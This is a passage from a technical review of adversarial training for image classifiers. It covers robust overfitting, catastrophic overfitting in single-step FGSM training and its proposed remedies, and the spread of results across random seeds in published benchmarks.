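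Choosing a good epoch for a weak class takes more held-out data than choosing one for the average. A set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has only about 100 per class. If a class has a robust accuracy of 25%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for an overall robust accuracy of 50%.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires a set of images that training never uses. After each epoch, researchers attack these images, measure the model's accuracy on them and save the weights if the accuracy is the highest so far. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 held-out images were enough to select a model within 0.2 points of the best one in the run.

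The method recovers a good model from a run that later gets worse, but it loses whatever the network would have learned afterward. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.75% at the most robust epoch to 84.82% at the end. Robust accuracy on training images also keeps rising after the best epoch, so some of the later learning might be useful if the network could stay robust on new images.

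### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here τ is slightly below 1. Training continues with θ as usual, and θ′ is used only for testing. This exponential moving average gives recent weights the most influence, whereas the average in Xiao and colleagues' theorem counts all weights from the run equally.

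Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared learning curves with and without weight averaging. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Without averaging, robust accuracy peaked briefly shortly after the second cut. The averaged weights reached a higher peak and stayed near it for about 25 epochs, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. The averaged weights also reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training.

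Averaging raised robust accuracy under a set of strong attacks by 1.41 points, or by 0.73 points when the training data included extra images. Ten runs without averaging had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.25 points in these two settings, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

Robust accuracy still declines eventually, even with weight averaging. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network with TRADES for 400 epochs, using τ = 0.999 for the averaging, and cut the learning rate once, two-thirds of the way through. Without averaging, robust accuracy rose sharply after the cut and then fell quickly. With averaging, it was higher and fell more slowly.

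This happens because older weights gradually lose their influence on the average. At τ = 0.999, the influence of any set of weights halves every 693 steps, or about seven epochs with their batches of 512 images. Thirty epochs after the cut, weights from before it make up only about 6% of the average. The rest come from after the cut, when the network was increasingly overfitted. A τ closer to 1 would delay the decline, but the average would also take longer to reflect the improvement just after the cut.

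Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that weight averaging works best when the averaged weights are about equally robust. They tested this with mixup, which prevented the decline in robustness but, without averaging, reached a lower peak than the standard method of only cropping the images at random. When they added averaging, mixup overtook the standard method.

CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, worked better still. With it, the averaged weights kept getting more robust throughout training and ended up 3.06 points above the standard method with averaging. The best CutMix model reached 60.07% accuracy under strong attacks. These results revise Rice and colleagues' conclusion about image changes, which had seemed unhelpful when combined only with early stopping.

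### Perturbing the weights

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) links the decline to how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. The paper measured this sensitivity by moving the network's weights in random directions, attacking the images again at each point and recording the loss. In its main CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss changed little with the weights before that peak but became increasingly sensitive to them afterwards.

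This seems to conflict with the falling sharpness that Feng and Paudice saw, but they held the attacked images fixed when measuring it and trained on far fewer images. Cutting the learning rate α also raises the sharpness limit 2/α, so after a tenfold cut, training can settle at a minimum ten times as sharp.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

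Here *v* is a change to the weights, *l* stands for a layer, and γ limits the change as a fraction of the layer's size. A relative limit is necessary because, in a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the predictions the same. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the images using the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch.
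3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these changed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with that gradient.

This favours flat minima. If the loss is *hw*²/2 and an attacker can move *w* by up to 0.1 from the minimum, the worst loss is 0.005*h*, which is 1 when the curvature *h* is 200 and 0.01 when *h* is 2. The second step needs one extra gradient computation, so each update with ten-step PGD takes 12 gradient computations instead of 11.

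Wang and colleagues compared several remedies, including their own, ReBAT. It penalizes differences between the current network's predictions and those of the averaged network, and it cuts the learning rate less sharply. The average therefore influences training, as it does in methods that reset the weights to their average. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs.

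| Method | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch | Unaltered images, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.51% | 42.31% | 84.67% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 82.59% |
| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 80.62% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 81.91% |

Weight averaging raises robustness at the best epoch, but robustness then falls slightly more than it does in plain training. AWP and ReBAT almost eliminate the decline but lower accuracy on unaltered images by a few points. When Wang and colleagues trained ReBAT with CutMix for 500 epochs instead of 200, its final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% to 51.32%.

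AWP beats plain training by 7.5 points at the last epoch but by only 2.6 at the best epoch. This agrees with *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), which attributes AWP's gain mainly to less overfitting. The paper also found that large weight perturbations significantly lowered the best robust accuracy, so making the loss less sensitive to the weights doesn't always make the network more robust.

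### More data and the position in 2026

Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images with labels from a classifier. Rice and colleagues had seen large swings with the same kind of data. The two groups used different networks, losses and batch sizes, any of which could account for the difference. Averaging the weights improved robustness even in Rebuffi and colleagues' run without overfitting.

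The extra images can be synthetic. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, also used images generated by a diffusion model trained only on the original CIFAR-10 data. These images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, compared with 60.07% for CutMix alone. Combining them with image changes such as CutMix raised it to 64.20%. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix mostly produce images close to those in the training set, which may limit how much they can add.

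Rebuffi and colleagues use held-out images to choose the best epoch, so their high accuracy with generated images doesn't rule out a decline in robustness later in training. The same is true of any leaderboard result for a single saved model. Testing whether large synthetic datasets remove the decline would require training well past the best epoch and reporting the whole robustness curve. Wei and colleagues noted in 2025 that training with generated data can improve robustness but requires far more data and computation.

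Researchers still treat robust overfitting as unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that explanations and remedies for robust overfitting have developed separately from those for catastrophic overfitting.

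## The sudden collapse of single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting, unlike robust overfitting, removes almost all of a model's robustness within about one epoch. After the collapse, the model is still robust to FGSM, but it misclassifies almost every image perturbed by PGD.

### Why researchers use one-step attacks

Researchers use FGSM because it takes much less computation than PGD. An epoch of FGSM training takes about twice as much as an ordinary epoch. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that FGSM training can come close to PGD training if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column is accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

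| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, stopped early | Original image | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM | Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
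| Seven-step PGD | | | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The full FGSM runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. Two of the FGSM settings ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and suggested it may be why earlier attempts to train with FGSM failed. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness, but the model is 14 points less accurate on unaltered images because it has had less training.

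### What happens in a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse at around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Since the model resists FGSM even on test images, it hasn't simply memorized its training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the failure as overfitting to a weak attack instead of to the training set. The paper also reports the same kind of collapse with a different one-step attack, so the collapse isn't unique to FGSM.

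The collapse is not visible in the training loss, because the loss measures performance only on images altered by FGSM. Detecting the collapse requires testing the model with a stronger attack.

### How a full step can miss the worst point

FGSM's single full step finds the worst change if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its slope is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that FGSM training collapses when the loss stops being locally linear.

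Gradient alignment measures linearity as the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse at epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

A loss with one input shows what goes wrong. Suppose a two-class model's loss on an image depends on a change of *s* levels, where *s* is between 0 and 8:

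$$\ell(s)=0.5+0.18s-0.03s^2$$

The slope is positive at *s* = 0, so FGSM takes the full step to *s* = 8. But the loss peaks at *s* = 3 and is lower at 8 than at 0.

| Attack | Change (levels) | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| FGSM | 8 | 0.02 | 98% |
| PGD with steps of 2 | 2 or 4 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Worst possible | 3 | 0.77 | 46% |

PGD moves to 2 and then to 4, where the slope is negative, so it goes back to 2. The model misclassifies the image at both points. It classifies the unaltered image correctly and is even more confident in the correct class on the FGSM image. Training on the FGSM image changes little because its loss is already close to zero, so the error at 3 remains.

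Real networks show the same pattern. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for training images whose loss falls when FGSM attacks them, and reports that a few appear before the collapse. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes FGSM-trained models that resist the largest allowed change but fail under smaller ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at a step size of 6/255 but much lower at 2/255.

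Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters, each of which responds to a small pattern in the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

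They prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights. This helps explain why FGSM works early in training, but not why alignment is lost so abruptly later.

### A collapse in steps of 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse on a finer timescale. Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Runs with three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

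Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average (τ = 0.9995) every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. The table compares the current weights at the last checkpoint before the collapse with those at the first checkpoint after it.

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
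| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout this period, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. To test them, Pan had to recompute the network's batch normalization statistics on 4,096 training images, because the averaged model did no better than chance with the old statistics.

The rise in accuracy on unaltered images fits the overshoot explanation. Once FGSM no longer makes images harder to classify, training on its output is close to ordinary training, which gives higher accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training does.

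Saving the weights every 25 batches showed that the main drop took only 75 batches. The cosine started falling earlier, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. None of Pan's once-per-epoch measurements gave a reliable warning. Weak attacks were also misleading, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

Of the validation images that the model initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with the smallest margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class tended to fail first. Images failed in a similar order in a second run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

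### The path from averaged to current weights

Pan then measured what happens between the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ and the current weights θ, using points on the straight line

$$\theta(u)=\bar\theta+u(\theta-\bar\theta),\qquad 0\le u\le1$$

At *u* = 0 the model has the averaged weights, and at *u* = 1 it has the current ones. Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and repeated the FGSM attack at each point on the line.

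The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. But on the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its starting value, and the curve bent downwards at a *u* of about 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so no gradient pushes them back.

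This fits the local-linearity account. The loss along the path is nearly flat only because training measures it with FGSM, which overshoots once the weights have drifted. The loss measured with PGD would rise along that path, as more predictions became wrong.

The figure of 7.5% makes the path look flatter than it is. Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which normally means spreading 40% of each label's probability evenly over the ten classes. The loss then can't go below about 1.44, and a model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a change of 7.5% is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values.

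A flat path also doesn't explain why the weights leave the robust region. Pan attributes the drift to random gradient noise, without a persistent push in any direction. But these paths come from plain FGSM training, which Pan says does have a persistent push.

The averaged weights stay robust partly because they lag behind the current weights. With τ = 0.9995, the latest 100 batches make up only 5% of the average, and newer weights take about 3.6 epochs to make up half of it. Lag doesn't easily explain the longest delays, though. Pan looked at 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the FastAT Benchmark in which the current weights had collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and hadn't collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

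Pan's informal argument that averaging cancels out the drift is less convincing. If the weights drift like a random walk, averaging over the whole run reduces the expected squared drift only to about a third of its final value, a much smaller reduction than Pan's formula implies.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones when robustness drops:

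1. After each epoch, measure the current model's PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Compare this accuracy with the best so far in the run.
3. If it is more than 8 points lower, continue training from the averaged weights.

Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run may have at most five.

Pan applied this rule to a different single-step method, which penalizes differences between the model's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule and none of the four did with it, though four runs are too few to rule out a substantial collapse rate with the rule.

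Only one of the four runs with the rule used any resets, and it used three according to the text but four according to a table. One seed that had collapsed without the rule finished safely with it but used no resets, so the rule can't have saved that run. Pan notes that merely adding measurements during training can alter the random draws and change which seeds collapse.

The 8-point threshold comes from comparing healthy and collapsing runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best. In the first bad epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. The table shows the final accuracy under AutoAttack for different thresholds.

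| Threshold (points) | AutoAttack accuracy of each run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
| 5 | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
| 8 | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 | 7.94% |
| 12 | 50.40%, 7.84% |

The run with a threshold of 10 used the seed that reached 50.61% with a threshold of 8, and the two runs were identical up to epoch 18. With the higher threshold, the reset came one epoch later and failed. By then the average included more of the collapsed weights, since each epoch replaces about 17% of it. A threshold of 3 caused two to five unnecessary resets per run but lowered accuracy only slightly. Since a late reset does far more damage than an unnecessary one, a threshold of 5 looks at least as good as 8.

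To check whether detecting the drop matters, Pan reset the same seed at epoch 18 regardless of its accuracy. This run reached 49.99%, so the reset itself prevents the collapse. Detecting the drop is still necessary in practice because nobody knows in advance when a run will collapse.

Constantly pulling the weights towards the average worked less well. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training.

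Resets don't always work even with Pan's chosen method. One run collapsed five times in 31 epochs and ended with an AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5%. Removing the limit of five resets raised this only to 15.14%, which Pan attributes to how the procedure picks the final model. The rule also can't detect a collapse that leaves PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images unchanged. In another collapsed run, that accuracy stayed at 59% while robustness on test images fell sharply.

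The rule also failed to fix plain FGSM training. The model reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as using the averaged weights without resets. With no limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 in 100 epochs because the average was losing robustness too. Pan studied the collapse in plain FGSM training, so the rule's success elsewhere supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Why random starts help, and for how long

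Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the attacks more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, while a random start also produces smaller changes.

To test whether the changes need to vary in size, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced ten-step PGD to change every pixel by the full 8/255 as well. Training with this version reached a robust accuracy of 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variation isn't necessary.

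They argue that random starts help because they make the changes smaller. If the noise moves a pixel in one direction and the attack moves it in the other, the two partly cancel. For noise of up to ε and a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10 levels out of 255, a random start reduces the root-mean-square change per pixel from 8 levels to 7.1, and a smaller change is less likely to overshoot. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and early stopping reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

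The collapse returns at larger perturbation budgets. In their 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and random starts extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) saw training with random starts fail earlier, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6/255 on SVHN.

Longer training has the same effect. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM didn't, though they didn't repeat the experiment with several seeds.

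*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the benefit of random starts differently, as an ability to recover from collapse. In its experiment, training used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The model lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust, while ordinary training with random starts collapsed after about 15,000 batches. Occasional strong attacks can therefore replace random starts, although this doesn't show that random starts work by the same mechanism.

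### Larger noise

De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, uses more noise and doesn't force the result back into the budget:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\eta+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Each value of the noise η is random between −2ε and 2ε. Suppose ε is 8 levels. If the noise moves a pixel by 12 levels and the attack adds another 8, N-FGSM keeps the full change of 20. Cutting the total back to 8 would give the same result as cutting back the noise alone, so the attack would have no effect on that pixel.

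N-FGSM avoided collapse at budgets where random starts failed. It matched or beat gradient alignment, another remedy, at about a third of the cost.

This result is evidence against the idea that random starts work only by making changes smaller. If the noise and the attack's direction are independent, the root-mean-square change in N-FGSM is about 1.53ε, or 12 levels for a budget of 8. Random starts give a much smaller change of 7.1 levels, yet training is more stable with N-FGSM.

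Noise may instead keep the loss closer to linear. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images and found it distorted after training with FGSM, with or without random starts, but not after N-FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the images increased gradient alignment, but using Cutout, Mixup or CutMix did not.

The collapse seems to come back on other kinds of data. Teymourian and colleagues used N-FGSM to train a model on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, with the settings recommended in the N-FGSM paper. The model classified 74.86% of unaltered images correctly but only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

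### Keeping the gradients aligned

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty on lost linearity to the training loss:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because reducing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It also helped two-step PGD, which can collapse at large budgets too. These results are stronger evidence for the local-linearity account than the drop in alignment alone, because they come from training that deliberately preserves linearity.

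Robustness still declined slightly in longer runs with GradAlign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting are separate problems.

GradAlign doesn't always prevent collapse, however. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, ran it three times on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, and all three runs collapsed to a final PGD-10 accuracy of zero. The original GradAlign experiments succeeded at the same budget, so the result probably depends on details such as the learning rate or the weight of the penalty.

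Mehouachi and Jabari, whose family of attack steps ranges from the scaled gradient to the sign, link the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure this with a participation ratio,

$$\text{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

where *g* is the gradient with respect to the image, $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute values and $\|g\|_2$ is its length. If all *d* values are equally steep, the ratio is *d*. If only 30 of 3,072 values have a slope and these are equally steep, it is 30.

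The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is $\sqrt{\text{PR}_1/d}$, which is 1 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. When the gradient is concentrated, FGSM therefore makes most of its changes where the slope is nearly zero and a little curvature can reverse their effect. Mehouachi and Jabari's method moves the step away from the gradient's sign and closer to the gradient itself, and needs no noise or extra penalty.

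### The backdoor explanation

A backdoor attack hides a small pattern, called a trigger, in some of a model's training images, so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. In a related technique, every training image contains a pattern that reveals its correct label, so the model learns the patterns and does badly on images without them.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, so the changes can carry information about the label. A model that learns to use this information will do well on FGSM images without becoming robust. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this.

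This could explain why a collapsed model is sometimes more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, final accuracy was 39.40% on unaltered images and 47.41% under FGSM. But overshooting can have the same effect. In the one-input example, FGSM raised the probability of the correct class from 61% to 98%.

To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the attack directions for each class and penalized directions close to that average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, this raised the final PGD-10 accuracy of training with random starts from zero to 34%. But the penalty could have helped for another reason, such as making the attacks more varied.

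They also measured the attack directions for different classes, which were clearly distinct in the healthy model but overlapped completely in the collapsed one. This is harder to reconcile with triggers, because a pattern that reveals the class should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each change.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, provide more direct evidence that patterns in the data matter. They caused collapses by giving the training images extra features that help identify the class but aren't enough for robust classification. This shows that such features can trigger a collapse, but not that FGSM creates the features by itself.

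Zhao and colleagues also tried remedies from research on backdoors. After a collapse, they trained the model on unaltered images for one epoch and then returned to adversarial training. This restored robustness, but they report that the collapse tends to recur. When they retrained only the first few layers, all three runs with random starts collapsed again.

A more lasting remedy was to penalize weights that were unusually large for their layer, which had been found in collapsed networks. This penalty kept all three runs stable at 16/255, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not.

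Pan's results suggest that the damage isn't confined to a few weights. Pan took the 20% of weight arrays that accounted for most of the change during a collapse and restored them to their earlier values. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Large outliers may still help to start a collapse, since Pan measured the change only after the collapse had happened.

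### Adapting the size of the step

If overshooting causes the collapse, shorter steps should help when the loss is strongly curved. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) takes shorter steps on images with large gradients. When the paper tested an existing method on different parts of the training data, with a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with small ones.

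SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, estimates the curvature instead. Let *r* be the slope in the attack's direction after a step of size α, divided by the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic and *r* is below 1, the best step is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 0.18 at the start and 0.06 after a step of 2 levels. So *r* is 1/3, and the formula gives a step of 2/(2/3) = 3 levels, which is where the loss peaks. If *r* is 1 or more, the slope isn't falling, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

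Training already computes the gradient at the original image for the attack, and it can get the gradient at the attacked image during the weight update, so SORA adds little computation. To achieve this, SORA departs from the formula by replacing α with a fixed value of 0.02, using a running average of *r* from earlier batches, and giving each pixel value a random step between zero and α*.

Teymourian and colleagues argue that training collapses because the model adapts to one fixed perturbation size, and that varying the size prevents this. Their ablation on PathMNIST only partly supports this argument. Removing the random step sizes barely changed PGD-10 accuracy, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature estimate reduced it to 17.23%, so the curvature estimate clearly matters more than random variation on this dataset.

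On CIFAR-10, SORA used its longest step size, 16/255, for almost all of training, so the step size hardly adapted. The formula gives this step size whenever *r* is above about 0.68. On PathMNIST, the step size kept changing, and SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

A fall in the cosine between the same two gradients can also be an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A reset rule like Pan's could use this signal during an epoch instead of waiting until the end.

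Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented collapse on six datasets. Tests of SORA by other groups would be stronger evidence, because GradAlign also prevented every collapse in its original tests on CIFAR-10 but failed in Zhao and colleagues' runs.

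## How much results differ between random seeds

With multi-step training on CIFAR-10, changing the seed usually changes robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. With some single-step methods, two runs can differ by more than 40 points because one collapses and the other doesn't. Many published tables give only a mean and a standard deviation for a handful of runs, which often obscures these collapses.

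### Noise from the attack and noise from training

Training and attacks both involve random choices, so the score can change when the same model is attacked again or when the same code is used to train a new one. Repeating the attack on a saved model measures only the noise from the attack, whereas repeating the training and testing each new model measures the noise from both.

Evaluating with AutoAttack adds very little noise. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four published models, and the standard deviations of the scores across seeds were between 0.000 and 0.018 points. Differences in software version had a larger effect, changing accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by up to 0.16 points. Consistent scores can still be too high if every run of the attack misses the same weaknesses.

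Accuracy varies between seeds even in ordinary training, without any attack. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained many ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They averaged 94.42% accuracy, but some exceeded 95%. After long training, seeds that did well on one part of the test set were hardly more likely to do well on another. The high scores therefore came mostly from happening to get more of those particular images right, rather than from better models.

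This suggests a yardstick for robust accuracy. If a model's errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation between runs is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where *p* is the average accuracy and *N* the number of test images. For 50% accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this is 0.5 points. The true figure should be lower, because some images are easy or hard for every model. A spread well above 0.5 points therefore means that the models really do differ in robustness.

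### Five runs of multi-step training

In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) published the score of every run, which is still uncommon. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times with ten-step PGD and five times with their own method, ADR, which softens the training labels using the predictions of the averaged model. The table shows percentage accuracy under 100-step PGD.

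| Run | PGD training | PGD training with ADR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.80 | 55.13 |
| 2 | 52.28 | 54.88 |
| 3 | 52.74 | 54.92 |
| 4 | 52.55 | 54.91 |
| 5 | 52.63 | 54.73 |
| Mean | 52.60 | 54.91 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The worst run with ADR beat the best run without it. With five runs of each, this would happen less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally good, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

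Wu and colleagues also conclude from ADR's smaller standard deviation that it is more stable, but five runs are too few to show this. If both methods had the same true spread and the scores followed a bell curve, the measured standard deviations would still differ by at least the observed ratio about half the time.

The paper's main results probably come from run 1, because their accuracies on unaltered images match that run's for both methods. Run 1 was also the most robust of the five for each method. Reporting the most robust run makes a difference of only about 0.2 points here, but the difference would be much larger for a method whose scores vary widely between runs.

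*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports similarly little variation between runs. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52% over five runs.

### The FastAT Benchmark

In their benchmark, published in April 2026, Pan and Yao ran every method with seeds 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack for nine of these methods. NuAT penalizes differences between a model's predictions on unaltered and attacked images, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear.

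| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
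| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19 | 25.00 ± 0.14 | 18.15 ± 1.11 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD and FGSM with random starts have similar means, but the standard deviation for FGSM is 67 times as large. The similar means are probably misleading, because Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it, and those two results differ by six points. If the FGSM models did use averaging, the fair comparison is with the 50.49% that PGD reaches with averaging.

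Pan and Yao's figures don't support their conclusion that stability tends to get worse on harder datasets. The median standard deviation across all methods is 0.22 points on CIFAR-10, 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet. Plain FGSM became less stable on Tiny-ImageNet, but ELLE and FGSM with random starts became more stable. NuAT's standard deviation fell from 3.29 to 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, although Pan and Yao describe its instability as intensifying. Its results there were consistently poor.

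### What the average hides

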